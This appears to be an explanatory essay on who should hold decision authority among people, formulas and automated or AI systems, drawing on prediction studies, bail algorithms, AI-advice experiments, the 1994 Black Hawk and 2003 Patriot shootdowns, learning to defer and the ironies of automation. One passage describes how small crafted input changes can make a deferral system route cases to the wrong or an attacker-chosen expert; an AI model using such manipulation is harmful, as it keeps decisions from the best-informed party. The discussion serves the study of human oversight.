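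A 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin bears more directly on who is best informed. Sarbin compared counsellors' predictions of students' first-year college grades with those of an equation that used only the student's high school record and score on an aptitude test. The counsellors had both of these, along with an interviewer's notes, the results of several other tests and an eight-page form about the student's life, and they also interviewed the student themselves. They did about as well as the equation for women and significantly worse for men. On a strict reading of the 1951 rule, the counsellors should have made the predictions because they had more information.

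In 1941, Phyllis Wittman tested a scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings from the patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, many of them vague clinical impressions. The scale was right for about 81 per cent of the 343 patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45 per cent, calculated from the figures Grove and Meehl give for each of five outcomes. Clinicians' observations were useful in this study, but a simple scale combined them better than the staff did.

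Meehl found about 20 such comparisons by 1954, and counted only one in favour of the clinicians. Grove and Meehl thought that even this one should have been a tie, because its authors had made a statistical error. By 1996 Grove had found 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. The reviewers counted a difference as decisive if it was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct:

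| Result | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Clinician clearly better | 8 |

In most of these studies the clinician had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than the clinician. Grove also left out comparisons in which clinicians could skip difficult cases but the formula could not. The clinicians' training and experience made little difference to the result.

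*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reports the full analysis, in which mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on how the team analysed them. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, though a believer in the 1951 rule would expect such rich, first-hand information to help them most.

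A likely reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. A clinician may give great weight to a troubled childhood on Monday and very little on Thursday, and a vivid interview adds more details to weigh inconsistently. The extra information may still be useful, but the studies show that these professionals, working from memory and impression, usually gained too little from it to make up for their inconsistency.

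These results are dated, because psychiatrists no longer use some of the categories and treatments involved and the machine was often only a sum of a few numbers. Clinicians also matched the formula in 64 studies, which leaves room for argument. Grove and Meehl would count these ties in the formula's favour because it generally costs less. That is fair if a clerk can collect the facts, but the saving is smaller if a clinician must first examine the patient to get them.

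### Judges and bail

Researchers have also used machine learning to make the same comparison for a decision with much higher stakes. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to return to court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law. The algorithm used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The judges had these facts, and could also see the defendant, hear the lawyers and notice whether any family had come to court.

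Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If judges jail people for good reasons that are missing from the file, those people may be riskier than released defendants with the same record, and an algorithm trained only on the released ones will underestimate their risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using differences between judges. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers knew how the people released by lenient judges had behaved. They had the algorithm choose which of these people to jail, until the share of defendants released was as low as a strict judge's. The algorithm chose better than the strict judges had. In a broader simulation, it could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9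 per cent fewer people without increasing missed dates.

Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released did not return to court. The judges' private information could have justified some of these releases, but the outcomes suggest that it often misled them.

A further test supports this explanation. The researchers trained another algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions from the case file. It reproduced the judges' general policy but left out what they had noticed in the courtroom and their mood that day. Using its predictions to decide whom to release produced better results than the judges' actual decisions. If the judges' courtroom observations had helped more than they hurt, removing them should have made the decisions worse.

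These are simulations, and no judge handed over a decision. A judge may also care about things the algorithm ignored, such as whether a defendant will lose a job. The researchers still found gains when they repeated the analysis with other outcomes, including violent crime, but no list of outcomes can cover everything a judge might reasonably consider.

The average also hides large differences between judges. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later study in which Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Some of the other 80 per cent may make them too. But because judges differ, evidence against them as a group is a weak reason for taking decisions from a particular judge. A court would first need to find out which judges the algorithm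 outperforms, and in which cases.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of a private fact that should override a formula. Suppose an equation gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. A broken leg is too rare for the equation to include, but anyone can check it, and it is almost enough on its own to rule out the trip. In the landing example, the equivalent would be a pilot seeing a snowplough parked on the runway while the sensor shows "good".

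People should be able to override a formula when they know a decisive fact that it lacks, such as a broken leg, but most of the facts that lead people to override formulas are less decisive. Suppose a formula is right in 90 cases out of 100. If its user overrides it in 5 cases, and it was wrong in 4 of them, the number of correct decisions rises to 93. If the user instead sees a special reason to override it in 20 cases, and is right in only 5 of them, the user corrects 5 errors and makes 15 new ones, so the number falls to 80. With two possible answers, overriding improves accuracy on average only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the user overrides. A user therefore needs much stronger evidence to override a formula that is right 90 per cent of the time than one that is right 60 per cent of the time.

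If clinicians often recognised real broken legs, more than 8 of the 136 studies should have favoured them. Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature in those eight that would show where clinicians do better, and found none. They attributed the eight results to chance and to the clinicians' additional information. However, studies of ordinary cases are poorly suited to detecting rare exceptions. A user could save one patient in a thousand by noticing something extraordinary, and the average would not visibly change.

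### People with AI advice

In many current systems a machine gives advice and a person makes the final decision, in the hope that the person will accept good advice, reject the rest, and so do better than either would alone. A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used AI that is now out of date.

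Two failures could produce this result, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a simple model to separate them. People may take too little of the advice, or they may be unable to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Let p be the person's accuracy and a the AI's, and suppose that they make their errors independently. Let h be the rate at which people accept correct advice, and f the rate at which they accept incorrect advice. The accuracy of a person with advice is then

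pa + p(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − p)ah.

The first term covers cases where the person and the advice are both right. In the second, the person is right and rejects bad advice, and in the third, the person is wrong and accepts good advice.

Applied to a pilot who judges the runway correctly 80 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, the formula gives these results:

| How the pilot uses the advice | Accuracy | Value in the landing example |
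|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| Accepts half of it, whether right or wrong | 0.85 | 3.8 |
| Always accepts it | 0.90 | 5.2 |
| Accepts 80% of correct and 40% of incorrect advice | 0.912 | 5.5 |

A pilot who cannot tell good advice from bad should accept all of the AI's advice, and so adds nothing to its decisions. To do better than the AI alone, the pilot has to reject incorrect advice at more than 2.25 times the rate of correct advice. If the AI's accuracy rises to 98 per cent, the threshold rises to 12.25 times. A more accurate AI is therefore much harder for the pilot to improve on, even if the pilot's skill has not declined.

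*Beyond AI advice* compares this arrangement with one in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. No one receives advice, so no one has to judge its quality. If the second pilot is as accurate as the first, and the two pilots and the AI make errors independently, the expected accuracy in the example is 0.928, for a value of 6.0. In practice, the second pilot will often misjudge the same patch of ice as the first. The second pilot would also have to decide 26 per cent of cases, which is a lot of extra work if both pilots are already busy.

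In a randomised trial published in 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage the patients in five written cases. Some could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the others had only the usual sources. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the trial found no sign that the combination was better than the model. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra time may be worthwhile in a quiet office, but in the controller's queue above, even a few extra seconds for each decision would matter.

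The public did much worse in a larger experiment from the same year. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

| | Models given the full scenario | People using the same models |
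|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. In many conversations they left out details the model needed, and sometimes they did not adopt the model's correct suggestion. Together, the person and the model had all the information, and the person had the authority to decide, but much of the information never got to where it could be used. The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are well behind those of late 2026. A newer model may ask better questions, but more medical knowledge alone would not have solved the problem, since these models already recognised the conditions when they had the facts.

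Advice can also change how much people find out for themselves, the subject of *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026). In the landing example, a look at the runway through haze is worth 2.4 to a pilot with no other information. The same look is worth only 0.16 to a pilot who already has AI advice that is right 90 per cent of the time, because looking seldom changes the best decision. The pilot may sensibly stop looking if it takes any real effort.

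This saves work as long as the AI stays accurate. Suppose its accuracy falls to 70 per cent and nobody notices. A pilot who relies on the advice alone loses 0.4 on average, while one who still looks, and lands only if both judgements are "good", gains 3.28. A one-session experiment could easily miss this danger, because people need time to learn that checking rarely helps. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments in which people use the same algorithm many times.

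## How to tell who is best informed in a given case

A pilot should go back to relying on his own eyes when his AI adviser becomes less accurate, but he may have no way of knowing that it has. The 1951 rule doesn't help him, because it assumes that somebody already knows which party is best informed. Finding this out also takes information, and each party can misjudge how well informed the other is.

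A designer can fix authority in advance by type of decision, as Fitts and colleagues did when they gave flight decisions to pilots and traffic flow to controllers. Authority can also pass at a defined event, as it did in 1940 when a fighter leader sighted the enemy. Finally, a person or program can assign each case as it comes by estimating who is more likely to be right.

Suppose a pilot in the landing example judges the runway correctly 95 per cent of the time in clear air but 75 per cent in haze. An automatic system with its own sensor is right 85 per cent of the time in both conditions, and half of all landings take place in haze.

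| Who decides | Average value |
|---|---|
| The pilot, always | 3.8 |
| The automatic system, always | 3.8 |
| The pilot in clear air, the system in haze | 5.2 |
| The same, but the crew misjudges the visibility one time in five | 4.64 |

A designer who fixes authority by type needs only each party's average record, and in this case the two records are the same. Passing authority at an event works better because haze is a sign of who is likely to be right, provided the crew recognises haze better than chance. However, this method ignores everything else, such as ice on the sensor on a hazy morning. Assigning each case separately could account for the ice, but only if somebody had a good estimate of both parties' accuracy that morning.

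### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The United States and its allies had closed the area to Iraqi aircraft to protect the Kurds, and the F-15s were checking it for intruders. An AWACS radar aircraft over Turkey had the job of identifying unknown aircraft and warning the fighters about threats. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review that the General Accounting Office made for Congress, and Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, describe who knew what:

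| Fact | Who had it | Did the lead F-15 pilot have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two Black Hawks had left the town of Zakhu for a place deep inside the zone | The helicopter crews and, in part, one AWACS controller | No |
| Unknown aircraft were flying low and slowly at a certain spot | The F-15 pilots, who reported it twice | Yes |
| Friendly identification signals were coming from near that spot | The AWACS crew, on their screens | He received one for about a second |
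| The wingman had not identified the helicopters | The wingman | No |

The controller who took the helicopters' departure call did not know which town their code word stood for, and did not look it up. He thought they would stay near the edge of the zone. Mountains then hid them from radar, and the AWACS crew assumed they had landed and removed the helicopter symbol from the screen. About seven minutes before the shootdown, the AWACS began to receive the helicopters' identification signals again. Four crew members could have seen them. In an opinion that GAO reprinted, the president of the Air Force's accident board found no evidence that any of the four recognised what the signals meant.

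The lead F-15 pilot made the decision. He flew past once, looked for three or four seconds, and took the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-designed type. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", and later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters.

The pilots should have reported the interception to the Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS who had the authority to stop it. He overheard the interception but did not intervene. He testified that he had been considering whether it was an Iraqi trap and had not expected the pilots to act so quickly. Some pilots believed the decision was theirs if they faced an imminent threat, according to Leveson and colleagues. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored another Airborne Command Element's order to break off an interception, and the director of operations had then told their representative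 that the officer's word was final. The accident board's report repeated a former commander's testimony that the Airborne Command Element had no decision-making authority, which GAO found inaccurate.

The 1951 rule does not clearly pick out anyone here. Its second half favours the pilots, who were closest to the helicopters and could see them. Its first half favours the controller, who knew that friendly helicopters were somewhere in the zone, which was a strong reason to hold fire. But the controller did not realise that this information mattered to the decision, and the pilot did not know that the controller had it. Somebody would have had to bring the facts together before the rule could be applied. The command officer was well placed to do so, because he could hear the pilots, question the controllers and stop the attack.

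There was time to call the command officer. The mission director told GAO that the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. GAO nevertheless thought it hard to say whether a call would have changed the outcome. This caution is reasonable, because the command officer shared the general view that the helicopter flights were not really part of the air operation, and might not have thought to ask about them.

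Silence from the AWACS may also have misled the pilot. A controller answered his second report by confirming a radar contact at that spot, but did not mention friendly aircraft. As an invented example, suppose an unknown helicopter has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly. If controllers warn pilots about 95 per cent of friendly aircraft, hearing no warning lowers that chance to about 0.6 per cent. If they warn about only 20 per cent, the chance is still about 8 per cent. A pilot who overestimates how much the controllers know will therefore greatly underestimate the chance that an aircraft is friendly when they give no warning.

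The general in command made a similar mistake. He flew with an F-16 squadron whose head had made a special effort to get the helicopters' schedule, so he assumed that every squadron received it. After the shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily flying orders and gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters. With both changes, pilots can get the facts without having to guess who has them.

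### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system in which a computer classifies the objects its radar detects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, and after each loss commanders changed how they controlled the decision to fire.

At first, authority depended on the type of decision, and a battery could fire in self-defence. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot computer classified a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

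The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), shows that the useful facts were scattered among several parties. The Tornado's crew knew who they were, but not that their aircraft had stopped identifying itself to others. The device that answers coded identification signals had probably lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. The air planners had published the speeds and heights that returning aircraft should follow, but had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Battalion headquarters had a wider view of the air traffic, but the battery could reach it only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

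The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British board thought they should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Hawley (2007) explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that this information did not reach operator training, and that the organisation taught crews to react quickly and trust the system.

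The crew sat beside the radar, so they were the right people to decide under the second half of the 1951 rule, which favors whoever is close to the source of information. Headquarters may have been a better choice under the first half, which favors the best-informed party, but it could hardly have taken over the decision within a minute on such a poor link. To follow the rule, somebody needed to give the battery the aircraft's return routes, the identification codes it lacked and the test results earlier, while there was still time. The British board also thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing, but waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile.

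Commanders now wanted a second look before each shot, so they kept the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, and that step in effect passed the decision to the computer. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened on 2 April. Radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the ballistic missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

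The tactical director had the widest view and meant to keep the decision until the threat was clearer, which was also the right choice under the 1951 rule. But the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and so gave the decision away unintentionally. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the US military investigation attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley thinks that the crews did what they were trained to do, and that the director did not deserve the reprimand that an Army board recommended.

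The Air Force then took over the authority to fire every Patriot missile, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to a party with a broader view of the airspace, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley thought the change took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

The crews' trust in the computer was also badly matched to the situation. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft during the campaign, and only nine hostile missiles that Patriot engaged. Two mistaken shots in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which makes the computer look almost perfect. But a crew needs to know how often the computer is right once it has declared something hostile. For US units, the figures that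 Hawley gives were much worse:

| Computer's classification | Times Patriot fired | Shots that hit a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 10 | 1 |
| Anti-radiation missile | 1 | 1 |

One case is far too few to estimate an error rate for anti-radiation missiles. But it shows that a good record with one kind of target is weak evidence of how a system will perform with another. The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more control.

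### Learning to defer

In both military cases, no one could reliably tell when another party should decide. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that tries to build this ability into a model. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel developed the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). The model either decides a case or passes it to a person, and learns which to do from past cases with known outcomes.

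Let m be the model's chance of being right about a case, h the person's chance, and c the cost of asking, expressed as a loss of accuracy. If every error is equally serious, the model should defer when

h − c > m.

Suppose a model judges runways, scoring 1 point for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 0.03 points if it asks a pilot. Asking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct judgement by more than three percentage points.

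| Conditions | Share of landings | Model's accuracy | Pilot's accuracy | Pilot's accuracy less the cost | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and dry | 60% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | Model |
| Patchy ice | 25% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.85 | Pilot |
| Glare from snow | 15% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.62 | Model |

The pilot is slightly more accurate in clear weather, but not by enough to justify the question. In glare the model is less sure than usual, but the pilot is worse still. This is why a model should not simply ask for help whenever its own confidence is low:

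| Arrangement | Accuracy | Accuracy less the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| The model always decides | 0.879 | 0.879 |
| The pilot always decides | 0.900 | 0.870 |
| The model asks when it is less than 90 per cent sure | 0.894 | 0.882 |
| The model compares itself with the pilot | 0.924 | 0.916 |

When some errors are worse than others, as in the original landing example, the model should compare expected payoffs instead of accuracies. The penalty for asking, c, also rises when the pilot already has other questions waiting.

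Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea on past medical records. Their system learned when to accept an AI's reading of a breast scan and when to leave the case to clinicians. On British data, it produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two clinicians, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. The clinicians had made their judgements before the system existed, so the study could not show how they would behave if they received only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

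### When confidence is miscalibrated

The comparison depends on the model's estimates of m and h. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct.

Suppose that the runway model is overconfident about patchy ice and estimates its accuracy there at 0.93 instead of 0.70. Because this is higher than 0.85, the system never consults the pilot, even where the model most needs help, so nobody notices the error. The overall result falls from 0.916 to 0.879, the same as it would be without the pilot.

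Underconfidence mainly adds to the pilot's workload. If the model estimates its accuracy in clear weather at 0.90 instead of 0.96, it passes those landings to the pilot too. Overall accuracy falls only to 0.904, but the pilot has to judge 85 per cent of landings instead of 25 per cent. The 0.904 figure doesn't account for the possibility that a busier pilot may become less accurate on patchy ice.

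A model can be well calibrated on average and still give no basis for choosing which cases to pass on. If it is right on 87.9% of landings and reports a confidence of 0.879 for every one, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is the same in ice as in clear weather. A designer should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of case that might have a different best decider. Rare cases are the hardest to check because there are so few examples, such as the single anti-radiation missile in the Patriot figures.

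The estimate of the person's accuracy can also be wrong. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed treating "ask the person" as one more answer the model can give, and training the model to choose among all its answers at once. This lets it concentrate on the cases it will answer itself. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick showed in 2022 that the method's estimates of the person's accuracy were not calibrated, and were sometimes not valid probabilities. They corrected this with a different training method that was no less accurate. However, a model that has learned to leave icy runways to one experienced pilot may serve a new pilot badly, because its estimate of the pilot's accuracy and its division of work came from the experienced pilot's record.

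Someone may also interfere with the choice deliberately. In 2025, Yannis Montreuil and colleagues showed that small, carefully chosen changes to the input can make a deferral system send cases to the wrong expert, or to one the attacker has picked. An attacker may therefore be able to cause a bad decision by keeping the case from the best-informed party, without having to deceive that party. In another 2025 paper, Montreuil's group described a system that consults several experts on a case instead of choosing one. This suits cases where different parties have different facts, as in 1994, though each extra question uses more resources.

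### Testing for private information

Before building a deferral system, a designer needs to know whether the person can add anything. A person who is less accurate than the model overall may still know something the model lacks, so comparing average accuracy isn't enough. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Rohan Alur and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such private information.

One way to test whether a human expert has information that an algorithm lacks is to find pairs of cases that are identical or nearly identical in the algorithm's data. For example, two patients may have the same test results, but a doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home. If the doctor knows nothing relevant beyond those results, swapping the two decisions should not, on average, make them less accurate predictions of who needed hospital care. The test swaps decisions at random within many pairs,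 measures the errors and repeats this many times. If the real decisions are nearly always more accurate than the swapped ones, the doctor probably has information that is missing from the data.

Suppose there are ten such pairs, and only one patient in each turned out to need care. A doctor with no private information has an even chance of admitting the right patient each time, and would get at least nine pairs right only about 1 per cent of the time. The same doctor would get at least six right about 38 per cent of the time, so six correct pairs would be no real evidence of private information.

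Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut, whom hospitals often assess with a standard risk score. These decisions appeared to contain information that the score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. It may then be best to find out what the doctors notice and add it to the score, or to consult them in certain cases, without giving them the whole decision.

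A positive result does not show that people use their information well. New York's bail judges, for instance, seem to have decided worse because of what they noticed in court. A negative result may only mean there were too few close pairs. If the pairs are not close enough, a doctor can appear to have private information when the difference between the patients was in the record.

A second paper by Alur, Manish Raghavan and Devavrat Shah, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), looks for cases where human judgement helps. It groups cases that the available algorithms cannot tell apart, then checks whether experts' judgements still predict the outcome within each group. In one X-ray task, radiologists could improve on the algorithm for nearly 30 per cent of patients, whom the method could identify in advance. Designers need this kind of evidence to decide which cases to defer.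 In *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), Ziyang Guo and colleagues measure how much one party's information could improve a decision that already uses the other's, which is close to what "best informed" must mean in the 1951 rule.

### Decision rights in teams of people and AI agents

Finding the best-informed party is useful only if that party has the right to act or to stop others from acting. In teams of AI agents, it can be unclear who has that right. Designers often give the agents titles such as planner, coder and critic. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) points out that such titles describe what each agent does but may not specify what it has the right to decide. For example, a critic may find a serious mistake but lack the authority to stop the experiment.

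Zheng and colleagues recommend listing who does each activity and who may make each important decision about it. Different parties can hold the rights to propose, approve, stop and reassign work. In AutoResearchClaw, a research system they describe, agents can move between stages by themselves, but a person decides whether to continue at certain checkpoints. Authority passes at a defined event, as it did with the Patriot launchers, so everyone has to know which event it is and who has control afterwards.

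Formal authority can also be misleading, because an agent that chooses which results a person sees may largely determine the person's decision, even if only the person can approve it. Zheng and colleagues think that approval is meaningful only if the person can examine the evidence and objections, ask for more checks and actually refuse. Their paper offers a framework for describing teams of people and agents, but does not test whether teams that use it do better.

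Giving a critic agent the right to stop experiments can make a large difference. Suppose that 20 out of 100 experiments are flawed, and the critic notices 18 of these but also objects to 8 sound ones. If it can only comment, and the planner acts on three comments in ten, the team stops about 5 of the flawed experiments. If each objection pauses the experiment until a person has looked at it, all 18 get a second look, but the 8 sound experiments are delayed unnecessarily.

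Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how much harm a delay would do. Over Iraq in 1994, letting any AWACS controller hold the fighters' fire would have delayed them by a few minutes. For a Patriot crew facing a real missile, a one-minute pause could be fatal.

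## Human supervisors, automatic systems and emergencies

Many automated systems rely on a person who watches the machine and can overrule it. The usual argument for giving this person the final say, which is close to the 1951 rule, is that an experienced operator understands the whole situation, including facts that no sensor records. But an operator can lose this understanding once a machine does the work, like the pilot who gets out of practice by relying on automatic landing equipment.

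Suppose the designers of an automatic landing system first test pilots who fly by hand. The pilots judge the runway correctly 95 per cent of the time and the computer 90 per cent, so in the landing example the pilots' decisions are worth 6.6 and the computer's 5.2. The designers therefore let the computer fly but give the pilot final authority. After a few years of watching the computer fly, a pilot who suddenly has to take over is right only 75 per cent of the time, and the pilot's decisions are worth only 1. The test results justified the pilot's authority, but they came from pilots who flew by hand, which pilots no longer routinely do under the new system.

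### Why the 1951 report wanted machines to monitor people

Three pages before stating their rule, Fitts and colleagues considered a design for future traffic control in which a person would stand by in case an automatic system failed. They thought it often might not work well, because people with little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. They cited the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. The watchers missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

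An alarm can get the attention of a controller who is monitoring an automatic system, but it cannot provide the knowledge needed to handle the emergency. To decide well, the controller has to understand the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. The controller would therefore have to follow the traffic continuously, which the authors considered one of the worst kinds of job for staying alert.

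They recommended the reverse, with people doing active, interesting work and machines checking it. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long worked this way, with people keeping the trains moving and mainly automatic equipment preventing collisions.

This advice supports the 1951 rule by keeping the human decider informed. It works best for safety rules that an engineer can write out completely in advance. A machine can check whether two aircraft are in the same place much more easily than whether a pilot has chosen a sensible route around a storm. The authors also accepted that people might be more dependable monitors than machines in some special cases. In the foreword, Morris Viteles warned that readers might question the authors' view of human monitors, and added that research could settle the matter.

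### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) developed the argument about industrial plants that run continuous processes. Hollnagel and Dekker describe an irony in this sense as a solution that increases a problem instead of reducing it. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers couldn't automate, including taking over when the automatic control fails.

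Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has only been watching may control the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. A plant that needs manual control is likely to be malfunctioning already, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

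The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. People who control a process by hand may arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it is running. They then keep in mind mostly their own predictions and decisions, which they cannot read off a dial. Someone who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds lacks this knowledge.

Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. If it works faster and takes more into account than a person can, nobody can follow its reasoning in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, although the company may have bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault, for example by compensating for a slow leak, which keeps the readings normal until it can compensate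 no further.

Logs and alarms still depend on someone paying attention. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the plant, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or else having them practise on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. The most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

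Bainbridge also recognised that operators have no useful role in some emergencies. If a plant is simple and cheap to stop, it should shut down automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

The paper is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, and it does not measure how fast skill disappears. Part of its evidence is an anecdote about a plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was present. They may have been bored, or may have understood the value of practice better than management did.

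### Measuring how much the supervisor decides

A supervisor with full authority may still have very little influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure this influence. Let Z be the action that the whole system takes, and let Y stand for everything the automation has measured, concluded and recommended. Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty about something in bits. The person's share of responsibility is

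H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

The denominator is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the automation's output, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The person's share is 0 if the output always determines the action and 1 if it gives no information about the action.

For a small example, suppose a computer recommends landing on half of all flights and diverting on the other half. A pilot makes every final decision, and rejects both kinds of recommendation equally often:

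| Recommendations the pilot rejects | Uncertainty that remains | Pilot's share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 100% |

The pilot has the same authority in every row. A higher share is not necessarily better. A pilot who decides by tossing a coin gets 100 per cent. If the pilot and the computer both judge the runway perfectly from separate evidence, they always agree and the pilot's share is 0, even though the pilot would catch the computer's first mistake.

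Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system in which software classifies objects as targets or non-targets and a person always makes the final decision. They assumed that this person is perfectly rational, has some separate information and knows how good the software is. If the software is more than twice as good as the person at distinguishing targets, the person's share falls below 20 per cent. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. If the two are equally good, the share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor.

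They conclude that simply demanding a human "in the loop" can be misleading, because people can carry the legal blame for outcomes they hardly affected. In the model, it makes no difference whether the person must approve each attack or can only stop it. But the model leaves out time. If the person has no time to respond, the attack does not happen when approval is required, but goes ahead when the person can only stop it.

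In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model's predictions with how people behaved in laboratory tasks and how responsible they felt. Both agreed well with the model, except that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system and took on more responsibility than was good for the result.

### Pilots who keep control of weapon release

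A designer can try to keep a supervisor involved by automating most of a task and leaving the last step to the person. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested this with twelve pilots in a flight simulator. In every run, the pilots steered along a path and corrected any abnormal lights and gauges. In some runs they also attacked ground targets entirely by hand. In others, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. In the rest, the computer handled the whole attack.

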